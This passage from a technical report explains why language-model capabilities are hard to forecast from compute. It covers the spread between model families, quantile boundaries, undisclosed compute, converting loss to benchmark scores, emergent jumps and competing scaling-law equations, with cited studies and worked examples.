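where x again counts powers of ten of compute. The average family starts at a and gains b points for each power of ten. The terms u_f and v_f are the family's own departures from that starting level and slope, and e is the model's distance from its family's line. If e is unrelated to the family, then

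variance at x = τ₀² + 2xτ₀₁ + x²τ₁² + σ²

Here τ₀² is the variance of the families' starting levels, and τ₁² is the variance of their slopes. The covariance between starting level and slope, τ₀₁, is positive if families that start higher also tend to improve faster. The last term, σ², is the variance of models around their own family's line, which includes seed noise.

The table uses made-up values of 2 points for τ₀, 1.5 for τ₁ and 1 for σ. Its last column repeats the calculation for families that start low but tend to improve faster.

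| x | Standard deviation around a family's own line | All models, no covariance | All models, covariance of -2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 4.7 |

With no covariance between starting level and slope, the spread nearly triples from x = 0 to x = 4, although each family is equally predictable at both points. Different starting levels alone would add the same amount of spread everywhere, so the growth comes from the slopes. With a negative covariance, the spread narrows as the families that start lower catch up, then widens after they overtake the others. An analyst with data only up to x = 1 would conclude that larger models are more predictable.

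Fitting a separate line to each model family would remove this growth, but Ruan and colleagues note that developers of open models usually train only three to five sizes. A line has two constants, so a fit to three models leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter.

### How much real families differ

Ruan and colleagues measured capability with a weighted average of eight benchmarks, which explained nearly 80% of the variation among the models. They plotted it against compute for twelve families. The slope ranged from 0.13 per power of ten for OPT, an early family from Meta, to 0.58 for CodeLlama. (The lines fit closely, but with so few models per family this is less impressive than it looks.)

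These slopes differ enough that the gaps between model families change visibly with compute. On the fitted lines, Falcon models were 0.13 ahead of OPT models at 10^22 FLOP and 0.29 ahead at 10^23. Other pairs converge as compute grows. A Qwen model trained with 10^23 FLOP matched a Llama-2 model trained with about 3.5 times as much, but by 10^24 FLOP that factor had shrunk to about 1.4 because Llama-2 had the steeper slope.

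Ruan and colleagues propose that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, and that the same S-shaped curve relates capability to results on harder tasks in every family. In their tests, this approach accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models. But to use the shared curve, a forecaster needs the model's results on simpler benchmarks. Before the model exists, the forecaster can only estimate its capability from the planned compute, using the line that relates the two for its family.

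*AI Cartography* estimates the variances directly, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models on six benchmarks. It plots scores against the number of parameters, so differences in the amount of training text also add to the spread. The reported variances imply that ten times as many parameters raised scores by about 11 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the 94% mentioned earlier). If the slopes are normally distributed, about one in seven is negative.

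Differences between benchmarks account for 30% of the variance in slopes, differences between contributors (the accounts that submitted the models) for 17%, and differences between architectures for 13%. Most of the rest comes from combinations of these. A forecaster usually knows which benchmark to forecast, but removing the benchmark part only reduces the standard deviation from 94% to about 79% of the average slope.

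The fan's shape is less certain than its existence. The main fit assumes that starting levels and slopes are uncorrelated, and it sets x to zero at one billion parameters. Together, these choices force the estimated spread to be smallest there, whatever the data. When the researchers allowed a correlation, the data could not determine all the variances.

A second analysis in *AI Cartography* estimates a general ability from the answers to individual questions. It gives that ability's slope a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for ordinary scores. The higher figure is weak evidence that different developers' models share a slope, because the researchers calculated it from how much the slope changed between random samples of questions.

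The choice of training text can change slopes even when one team controls everything else. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 85 models on each of three collections of text, using the same architecture and the same compute budgets. They followed the ratio between a model's errors on two kinds of test material:

error ratio = γC^Δ

The ratio rises with compute when Δ is positive and falls when Δ is negative. Models trained with 10^18 FLOP on either of two text collections did about 21% worse on humanities questions than on science and mathematics questions. At 10^20 FLOP, the gap was 12% with one collection and 4% with the other, a difference caused by the training text.

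### Newer recipes and practice for the test

Epoch AI's table of results on GPQA Diamond includes several models trained with roughly the same compute. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 25% |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | January 2024 | 8.0 × 10^23 | 21% |
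| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 43% |

Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the differences in compute in this table would account for only about 3 points, but the scores differ by up to 22. DeepSeek-V2 scored higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 33% with about twenty times the estimated compute.

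Release date is only a rough guide, though, since DeepSeek LLM 67B came out six months after Llama 2-70B and scored lower. Architecture doesn't explain everything either. DeepSeek-V2 and DBRX are both mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so need less compute for their size. DBRX, released two months before DeepSeek-V2, used more than twice the compute but scored only 30%.

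If a better training recipe has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor k at every scale, it adds b log₁₀ k points to every score, where b is the slope in points per tenfold increase in compute. The lines for the two recipes then stay parallel. With a slope of 12 points, a recipe equivalent to three times the compute adds about 6 points to small and large models alike. The gap between the lines changes only if k changes with compute. For example, if k is proportional to C^0.25, the slope rises by a quarter, to 15 points.

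Newer models may also score higher partly because they were better prepared for the test. A developer can train a model on material that resembles a benchmark's questions without using the questions themselves. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, cite work by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt on this practice, called training on the test task. It can make benchmark scores look more predictable, and it confounds comparisons between older and newer models. If newer models have had more of this training, its effect appears as extra capability when scores are plotted against compute.

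Post-training can affect some benchmarks much more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that raw models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge), but far below them on MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions). In *AI Cartography*, the ability specific to IFEval was 1.82 units higher in models with a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, but hardly changed with model size. The models with a chat template were about 1 unit lower on the ability specific to MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, though that estimate was less stable.

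In extreme cases, one model can score far above others with identical pretraining. Zhang and colleagues cite Benchmaxx, a model built on Llama-3.2-1B that scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The next best model with the same base scored 36%. They did not investigate the cause, but note that isolated jumps like this can come from leaked questions or tuning to the benchmark.

One test for inflated scores used AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It predicted the AIME scores of 90 models from their scores on an older mathematics benchmark, then checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. They did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). This method would also miss any test preparation that raised both scores.

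### Compute that developers don't disclose

Some of the score differences between models listed with the same compute arise because their actual compute differed. Meta published the training compute for Llama 3.1-405B, but outsiders have to estimate it for many other models. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Its estimate for GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, relies on a speculative figure of 200 billion parameters and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI estimated compute from a reported training cost of under 20 million euros, a rental price for chips and an assumed rate of chip use.

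If the error in log₁₀ compute has standard deviation ω and the slope is b, the error adds b²ω² to the variance of the scores. GPT-4's interval implies an ω of about 0.22. With a slope of 12 points per power of ten, that adds a spread of about 2.7 points. For GLM-4, a tenfold error in compute would shift its score relative to the curve by 12 points. The rough compute estimates are all for models above 10^25 FLOP, whereas most of the smaller models have published sizes and token counts. The scatter could therefore widen with compute simply because developers disclose less about their largest models.

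Random errors in compute also flatten the fitted line, by a factor of

Var(x)/(Var(x) + ω²)

where Var(x) is the variance of true log compute among the models. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in log compute and an ω of 0.22, the slope comes out about 16% too low. An analyst can't fix this by collecting more models with equally poor estimates.

An accurate figure for a model's training compute can still leave out other compute that contributed to its performance. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash by distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one, here Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI notes that Flash's compute therefore implicitly includes Pro's. A plot that counted only Flash's own training would make it look unusually efficient.

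### Fitting the upper edge

An ordinary fit estimates the average score at each level of compute. Quantile regression instead estimates the score that a chosen share of models falls below. To find the 0.98 quantile, the analyst minimizes the sum of a lopsided penalty over all models:

penalty = 0.98r if r is positive, and -0.02r if r is negative

where r is the model's residual. Suppose there are 100 models at one level of compute. Raising the curve slightly reduces the penalty by 0.98 units for every model above it and adds 0.02 for every model below. The two effects balance when 2 models are above the curve and 98 below.

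The method doesn't assume constant variance, so it is useful for data whose spread widens. In the made-up example with no covariance and normally distributed scores, the 0.98 quantile is about 5 points above the average at x = 0 and about 13 points above it at x = 4. An analyst who fits a high quantile and the median can use the distance between the two curves to see how the spread changes.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to estimate how well a model with a given amount of pretraining compute could score after good post-training. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones, covering six benchmarks and releases from 2022 to 2026. Each model's position on the horizontal axis was the compute used to pretrain its base model, so every fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B had the same x. For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 0.98 quantile:

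boundary = y₀ + L/(1 + e^-(a + βz))

Here z is log₁₀ compute, y₀ is the curve's lowest level, L is its total rise, a sets its position and β sets its steepness. The curve isn't fitted to the highest score at each compute level because that score depends on how many models people happened to train. With normally distributed scores, the best of 10 models is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, even if nothing else has changed.

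They then divided the leaderboard models into four consecutive periods, the first running through mid-2024 and the last covering the first quarter of 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and checked it against the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many newer models scored above it on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval.

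An error of 2 points in this share could mean that 4% of newer models scored above the boundary, twice the intended number. The error can't exceed 2 points in the other direction, because no more than 100% of models can be below the boundary. A useless boundary set at a perfect score for every model would therefore pass. The average penalty is a better test because it also counts how far models are below the boundary. On newer models, the S-shaped boundary's penalty was about 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute, so taking compute into account helped, but not enormously.

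The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. In the last period, only 17 base models had ten or more versions on the leaderboard, and Llama-3-8B alone had 197. Versions of one base share its strengths and weaknesses, so they give much less evidence about compute than the same number of separately trained models would.

In newer evaluations, the mathematics boundary kept moving up, mainly among models with the most compute, with little sign of a general rise among smaller ones. Improvements in training recipes that help more at larger scales would produce this pattern, though the comparison can't separate better post-training from better base models. In another fit, based on parameter count and release date, the 0.98 quantile for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest models. Newer models of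 a given size may have been trained on more text, so some of this gain may come from using more compute.

### What a high quantile leaves out

The 0.98 boundary is the score that only 2% of models in this population beat at a given level of compute. A laboratory can use it to set an ambitious target, or a regulator to make a cautious assumption about what a model might do. For 10^24 FLOP, Zhang and colleagues estimate the boundary at 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

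A model drawn at random from the population has a 2% chance of beating the boundary, so their description of the boundary as performance that a developer can expect to reach with high probability doesn't hold for a single such model. A developer would need about 35 independent attempts for an even chance that at least one succeeds. Trying many post-training recipes on one base model can help, but those attempts aren't independent.

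The boundary doesn't show how the typical model scores, or how far the top 2% of models score above the boundary. The missing information about the top models matters more for safety, because people designing safeguards have to anticipate exceptionally capable models. Fitting curves for the median and a still higher quantile would help, but an extreme quantile takes far more data, since only one model in a thousand should score above the 0.999 quantile curve.

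The boundary also depends on who submitted models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this selection could shift it, and that a new type of recipe could raise it at the same compute. Their checks on newer leaderboard models test whether the boundary holds over time, but not whether it extends to more compute than anyone has used. When they examined frontier models separately, scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but those on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME did not.

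### An unknown developer's next model

A regulator who doesn't know a model's recipe can't predict either noise or differences between families, so the forecast interval is equally wide whichever causes the spread. In the made-up example with no covariance, a forecaster who knows only that a model will be at x = 4 needs a 95% interval of about 12.5 points either way. Someone who also knows the family's line needs about 2 points either way.

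But differences between families can be measured in advance, and noise can't. Two models from the same family tend to miss the average in the same direction, with a covariance of τ₀² + x₁x₂τ₁² when τ₀₁ is zero. For models at x = 2 and x = 4, this is 4 + 8 × 2.25 = 22. If the regulator sees the result at x = 2, the variance of the forecast at x = 4 falls from 41 to

41 - 22²/14 ≈ 6.4

where 14 is the variance at x = 2. The standard deviation falls from 6.4 points to 2.5. One test of a model with a hundredth of the compute has therefore removed most of the uncertainty, and a test at a tenth of the compute would reduce the standard deviation to 1.7. If the growing spread had come from independent noise in each run, neither test would have helped much.

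These reductions depend on the smaller and larger models sharing a recipe, including post-training, and on the new family resembling those already in the data. With only ten families, the estimate of τ₁ is uncertain by about a quarter, and a new recipe may produce a slope outside the range of all ten.

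## Why are benchmark scores harder to predict than loss?

Loss is an average of continuous numbers, while a benchmark score is a count of right answers. To get from loss to a score, the testing software compares the right answer with a few wrong ones and records only which one ranks highest. This makes scores harder to predict than loss, even when one developer trains every model with the same recipe.

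### From loss to score

On many multiple-choice benchmarks, the software doesn't ask the model to write anything. It calculates the probability that the model gives to the text of each option, and marks the question as right if the correct option has the highest probability. The result follows from the model's loss on the right answer (summed over its tokens) in three steps:

probability of the right answer = e^(-loss)

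share of the right answer = its probability / total probability of all the options

result = 1 if the right answer has the largest share, otherwise 0

The table takes a made-up question with four options through these steps.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 3.00 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong option | 0.01 | 0.06 |
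| Probability of the other two options together | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Share of the right answer | 50% | 40% |
| Result | right | wrong |

The larger model has a much lower loss on the right answer, but it gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option grew even faster.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) measured how much predictability is lost at each step in calculating a benchmark score. Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between compute and the result on each question across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Converting the logarithm to a probability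 can't change a rank correlation, because the models stay in the same order. When the right answer's probability was compared with those of the wrong options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

Some of the last drop is unavoidable. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, the rank correlation is 0.58, even if every model family starts getting that question right at exactly the same scale. But this can't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because the measures before and after that fall are both continuous.

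Schaeffer and colleagues attribute that fall to the probabilities models assign to the wrong options. As compute grew, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, probably because larger models are better at recognising what an answer looks like. But the probability of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude among questions with the same probability for the right answer.

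Averaging over a whole benchmark doesn't cancel the variation in how models spread probability across the wrong options. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes whether a question is scored as correct only if one of them is close in probability to the right answer, and the average probability of the wrong options doesn't show how often that happens. Two models with the same average loss on the right answers can therefore have different scores.

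### Noise from a limited number of questions

Scores also have a source of noise whose size depends on the score itself. If a model would get a share p of all possible questions right, its score on n randomly chosen questions has a standard deviation of

√[p(1 - p)/n]

This sampling error is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Many analysts convert scores to logits before fitting a curve. The logit of a score p is ln[p/(1 - p)], the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and it has no upper or lower limit. On the logit scale, the sampling error is about 1/√[np(1 - p)] for n questions, which is smallest at 50%. The table shows both errors for a benchmark with 200 questions.

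| True score | Sampling error, points | Logit | Sampling error, logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | -2.20 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.20 | 0.24 |
| 98% | 1.0 | 3.89 | 0.51 |

As models improve from 10% to 50% accuracy, their scores scatter more widely in percentage points and less widely in logits. Neither trend means that larger models are harder or easier to predict. An analyst can account for the changing variance by fitting the number of correct answers with a binomial model, and then checking for more scatter than that model predicts.

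The formula assumes a fresh set of questions for each model. In practice all the models usually answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers their scores together. Suppose that repeated training runs would get question i right with probability p_i, independently of the other questions. The variance of the score between runs is then

[p(1 - p) - variance of the p_i]/n

where p is now the average of the p_i. This is less than the binomial variance, and it is zero if every run gets the same questions right. It can be far too low if the questions aren't independent, as when some seeds acquire a whole ability and others don't.

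Adding questions doesn't remove noise that comes from the model. Heineman and colleagues found that scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, changed a lot from one checkpoint to the next even though the sampling error was small.

### Curves with a floor and a ceiling

A power law has no upper limit, so it can predict benchmark scores above 100%. If a score rises from 30% to 45% with ten times the compute, a power law multiplies it by 1.5 for each further tenfold increase, predicting 67.5% and then 101%. Fitting the power law to the error rate instead avoids this problem but fails when models score near chance. Small models get 75% of four-option questions wrong however much their compute varies. A power law fitted to this flat stretch predicts no progress, and one fitted to larger models implies that small ones do worse than guessing.

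The usual remedy is a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that Zhang and colleagues used for their boundary:

score = g + (c - g)/(1 + e^(-k(x - m)))

Here x is the logarithm of compute, g is the score from guessing, c is the ceiling, m is the midpoint of the rise and k sets its steepness. The curve assumes that scores never fall, that they rise only once, and that the second half of the rise mirrors the first. Wrongly labelled questions can keep the true ceiling below 100%. The ceiling can also be hard to estimate from small models, because the curve is almost exponential far below the midpoint and many combinations of c and m fit about equally well.

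Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose a simpler curve. They first rescale each multiple-choice score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, then fit

-ln(rescaled score) = A C^(-α)

They call this a power law because the negative logarithm of the score follows one, but the score follows an S-shaped curve in log compute. The curve is steepest at a rescaled score of 37%, whereas a sigmoid is steepest at 50%, and it has only two constants to estimate.

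Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.0% of the true score, compared with 6.4% for a two-step method that predicts loss first and then converts it to a score with a sigmoid. The 2.0% appears to cover only five multiple-choice benchmarks, whose individual errors average exactly 2.0%. Over all twelve benchmarks the average error was 4.7%, and on one set of programming problems it was 13.4%. An equation with an extra bend and more constants did no better, with an error of 5.0%.

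The researchers excluded runs that scored within 5 points of chance from the fit. They also found that forecasts became reliable only above some level of compute, which differed between tasks. A forecaster whose models all still score near chance therefore can't use this curve either.

### How well score forecasts have worked

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested a two-step method on a much larger extrapolation. They trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then forecast the benchmark scores of models with 7 and 13 billion. Training the 13-billion-parameter model took about 200 times as much compute as training the small model that used the most. The first step predicted the loss on the right answers from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, using an equation with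 the same form as Chinchilla's. The second step converted that loss to a score with a sigmoid.

| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
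| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

On the first four benchmarks, the forecasts were within 2 points, except on HellaSwag, where they missed by 2.1. On the other four, they missed by an average of 6.9 points.

The largest misses came from errors in the fitted curves, and noise and wider scatter among large models had little to do with them. Both forecasts for ARC-Challenge were more than 10 points too low. With 1,172 questions, the benchmark's sampling error is about 1.4 points, and the score varied by only 0.4 points over the last ten checkpoints of the largest small model. The first step predicted too high a loss, and the sigmoid gave too low a score even when the researchers supplied the true loss.

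Bhagia and colleagues suggest checking in advance which tasks are noisy, because tasks whose loss varied more between checkpoints also had larger errors in the second step. The correlation was 0.82 over ten tasks, but it falls to about 0.33 without Winogrande. They had left Winogrande and one other task out of the main forecasts because scores didn't rise steadily among the small models.

The successful forecast on MMLU also depended on the test format. The researchers compared the probabilities that models assigned to the full text of each answer. In the more common format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter, which models only start to do well at several billion parameters, so the small models would have given the researchers almost nothing to extrapolate from.

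It isn't clear whether predicting loss first helps or hurts. When Bhagia and colleagues combined their two steps into one equation, the error grew on four of the eight tasks and shrank on the other four. Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting scores directly from compute was clearly better, but they used a different equation and extrapolated over a much shorter distance.

Another approach is to forecast an average over many tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, fitted

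average error rate = ε - k e^(-γL)

where L is loss on general text and ε, k and γ are constants. Using a twentieth of the compute, they forecast a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate on 17 tasks. The forecast missed by between 0.05% and 2.9% of the true value, depending on the training text. For single tasks, the misses ranged from 2% to 82%.

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and equally large, the error in the average would typically be about a quarter of the error on a single task. But the best result, an error of 0.05%, rose to 10.6% when Gadre and colleagues left one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit. They had also chosen the 17 tasks because a model with 154 million parameters could already beat chance on them by at least 10 points, so the average can't be used to forecast an ability that small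 models lack.

To choose better benchmarks, Heineman and colleagues divided each benchmark's signal (the gap between the best and worst of a group of similar-sized models) by its noise (the variation between a model's last few checkpoints). Small models' scores on benchmarks with higher ratios were better predictors of which training text would produce the better large model. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios predicted this better than the full exam, despite having fewer questions.

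They also found that some individual tasks, including the general-knowledge quizzes TriviaQA and Jeopardy, were easier to forecast than averages over many tasks, so averaging does not guarantee a better forecast. Choosing benchmarks by this ratio could also leave out the abilities that matter most for safety, if only noisy benchmarks measure them.

### Tasks that don't follow the curve

The 17 tasks that Gadre and colleagues averaged came from a set of 46. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy to show a clear trend, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

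The 39% comes from these models and tasks, and another set could give a very different share. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and a task that shows no trend among small models may show one among larger models. BoolQ scores had no visible trend in a second set of experiments because the models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a trend appeared over the wider range in Gadre's data. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's data but improved smoothly in the second set of experiments, which used more answer options per question, among other differences.

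The choice of validation data, the held-out text used to measure loss, could even reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues plotted loss against scores on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, for models trained on C4, a collection of web text, and models trained on another collection, RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on computer code.

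The models and their scores were the same in both plots. Changing the validation data only moved the points sideways, by different amounts for the two groups. This problem affects two-step forecasts that predict scores from general loss, but not plots of scores against compute.

### Are sudden jumps real?

Some benchmark scores stay flat as models scale up and then jump, and researchers have long disputed whether these jumps are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if models perform at chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it. They listed 137 examples. If the jumps are real, forecasts from small models could miss an ability completely.

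In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right independently with probability q, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The score is then q^10, so as q rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model improves steadily, but on a 200-question test it would usually score zero at first and then seem to acquire the ability suddenly.

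This explains some jumps but not all of them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues found a loss threshold below which certain abilities appeared, and that the threshold remained under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, also cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the losses on individual examples.

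A continuous metric doesn't always make results predictable. In their later study, Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. It correlated no better with compute than the right answer's share of the probability across the options, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Zhao recommends further checks before calling a jump in scores real, such as changing the prompts and scoring easy and hard questions separately.

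### What a better metric or equation can repair

A better metric helps most when pass-or-fail scoring hides steady progress. Heineman and colleagues replaced scores with bits per byte, a measure of loss on the right answer, and forecast error fell on 73% of benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, it fell from 23.6% to 1.0%, but on SQuAD, a reading test, it rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. To predict how many programs will work, a forecaster still has to convert the loss back to a score, which brings back the original difficulty.

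Because the wrong options cause much of the trouble, Bhagia and colleagues tried including them in the loss. The error for MMLU at 7 billion parameters rose from 1.3% to 18.3%. The new measure predicted scores better on some tasks when they already knew its value, but it was harder to extrapolate from small models.

Averaging the loss removes information that a better equation can't recover, though the equation can prevent impossible predictions below chance or above 100%. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave sigmoid fits the true future loss, which no real forecaster has, and the fits still missed by an average of 3.6 points over 66 tasks. A neural network that was given the losses on individual tokens and the scores from the first fifth of the training run missed by 2.0 points.

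Most of that gain seems to come from earlier scores in the same training run rather than from the detailed losses. On ten standard benchmarks, the average error was 3.6 points for the sigmoid, 2.1 for a network given only earlier scores, and 1.8 for the full network. Those scores help a developer partway through a run but not one deciding whether to start it.

An equation that uses loss alone cannot fit some reversals, because it gives only one score for each value of loss. If two models have the same loss but different scores, as in the CoQA comparison, no curve can pass through both points. The analyst has to add whatever distinguishes the models, such as their training text, to the equation or fit each group separately.

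Benchmark scores can also change direction beyond the tested range. If scores fall among small models and would recover among larger ones, a U-shaped curve can describe the whole path once the larger models exist. Until then, the data contain only the fall, and a smooth curve fitted to them can keep falling, level off or turn upwards, depending only on the shape the analyst assumes.

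## How far do curves that fit equally well disagree beyond the data?

Researchers have proposed many equations even for loss, which is easier to forecast than a benchmark score. Several fit the losses of small models to within about 1%, but their forecasts beyond the data can differ by much more.

### What the rival equations assume

In symbols, the Chinchilla equation is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The equation has separate terms for model size and training text, so doubling the training text lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one.

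In an equation that Kaplan and colleagues used, size and text interact:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

Here N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are constants. The outer exponent applies to the whole sum, so the benefit of extra text depends on the size of the model. The same exponent also sets the rate at which loss falls with text, which leaves less freedom to fit the data. The equation puts no floor on loss.

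The Meta researchers behind *Skaling* combine the two equations:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla equation. With k below 1, extra text helps a large model more than a small one. The researchers tested for this interaction without assuming any of these equations, by estimating the slope of the loss from neighbouring runs, and found it throughout the grid of runs they examined. Its strength varies a lot, with a fitted k of 0.31 on their own runs, 0.77 on the Chinchilla data and as high as 0.90 on models trained on code. They note that poorly tuned training settings could also change the apparent interaction.

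Farseer, the equation that Li and colleagues proposed, goes further and lets the exponent for text change with model size:

L = e^(a₃N^γ + b₃) + e^(a₂N^β + b₂) D^(-A(N)), where A(N) = e^(a₁N^α + b₁)

The first term is the loss that a model with N parameters would reach with unlimited text. The equation has nine constants, compared with five for Chinchilla and six for Skaling.

A broken power law lets the slope change partway along the curve. With one input x, such as compute, and one break, it is

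L = E + b x^(-c) [1 + (x^g/d)^(1/f)]^(-f)

On log-log axes, the excess loss has a slope of -c well before the break and -(c + g) well after it. The constant d sets where the break occurs, and f sets how sharp it is. Another version of the formula makes the curve flatter after the break instead of steeper. Each additional break adds three constants.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken law to several inputs at once, including the learning rate. It also adds terms that let the loss rise again when a model overfits or the learning rate is too high.

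Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose an equation for training that repeats the same text:

L = E + (L₀ - E)h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

T is the total amount of text the model processes, counting repeats, and D is the amount of unique text. The last term in h represents overfitting, which is worst for a large model with little unique text. L₀ is the loss from guessing every token with equal probability, so the curve has an upper limit as well as a lower one. In the Chinchilla equation, by contrast, the predicted loss grows without limit as the amount of text shrinks to zero.

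### Errors on larger runs

In the largest of these tests, the Skaling researchers sorted the published Farseer runs into 14 groups by the amount of text per parameter. They held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, 112 in total, and fitted every equation to the rest. The average error on the held-out losses was 0.60% for the Skaling equation, 0.80% for the Farseer equation and 2.34% for the Chinchilla equation.

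The researchers also fitted a simple power law with a floor, E + AC^(-a), separately within each group. Its average error was 0.99%, but in the groups with close to the best amount of text per parameter, its error was 0.77%, lower than the Skaling equation's 0.88%. A developer who always uses the same ratio of text to parameters may therefore not need an equation with two inputs.

The table lists other tests on larger runs. The figures for Caballero and colleagues are root-mean-square errors in the logarithm of loss, which are close to percentage errors when this small.

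| Test by | Held-out runs | Error of the team's own equation | Error of the Chinchilla equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Skaling* | 112 high-compute Farseer runs | 0.60% | 2.34% |
| *Skaling* | 7 runs beyond the Farseer grid | 2.31% | 2.46% |
| *Skaling* | 3 runs beyond Meta's own grid | 0.70% | 5.17% |
| Li and colleagues | 6 runs outside the fitted grid, with up to 25.1 billion parameters | 0.50% | 2.68% |
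| Caballero and colleagues | Larger Chinchilla runs | 0.4% | 1.7% |

In every row, the winning equation comes from the team that ran the test. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a team usually knows best how to fit its own equation, and it chooses which data to use. For example, Li and colleagues report an average error of 0.50% for the Farseer equation on their six runs. When the Skaling researchers fitted the same equation and tested it on seven larger runs from the same project, they got 2.43%. Their result changed a lot each time they refitted to a different part of the data, and trying several optimizers, including Farseer's original fitting procedure, didn't help much. Their error for the Chinchilla equation was close to the one that Li and colleagues reported, so harder test runs probably don't explain the difference.

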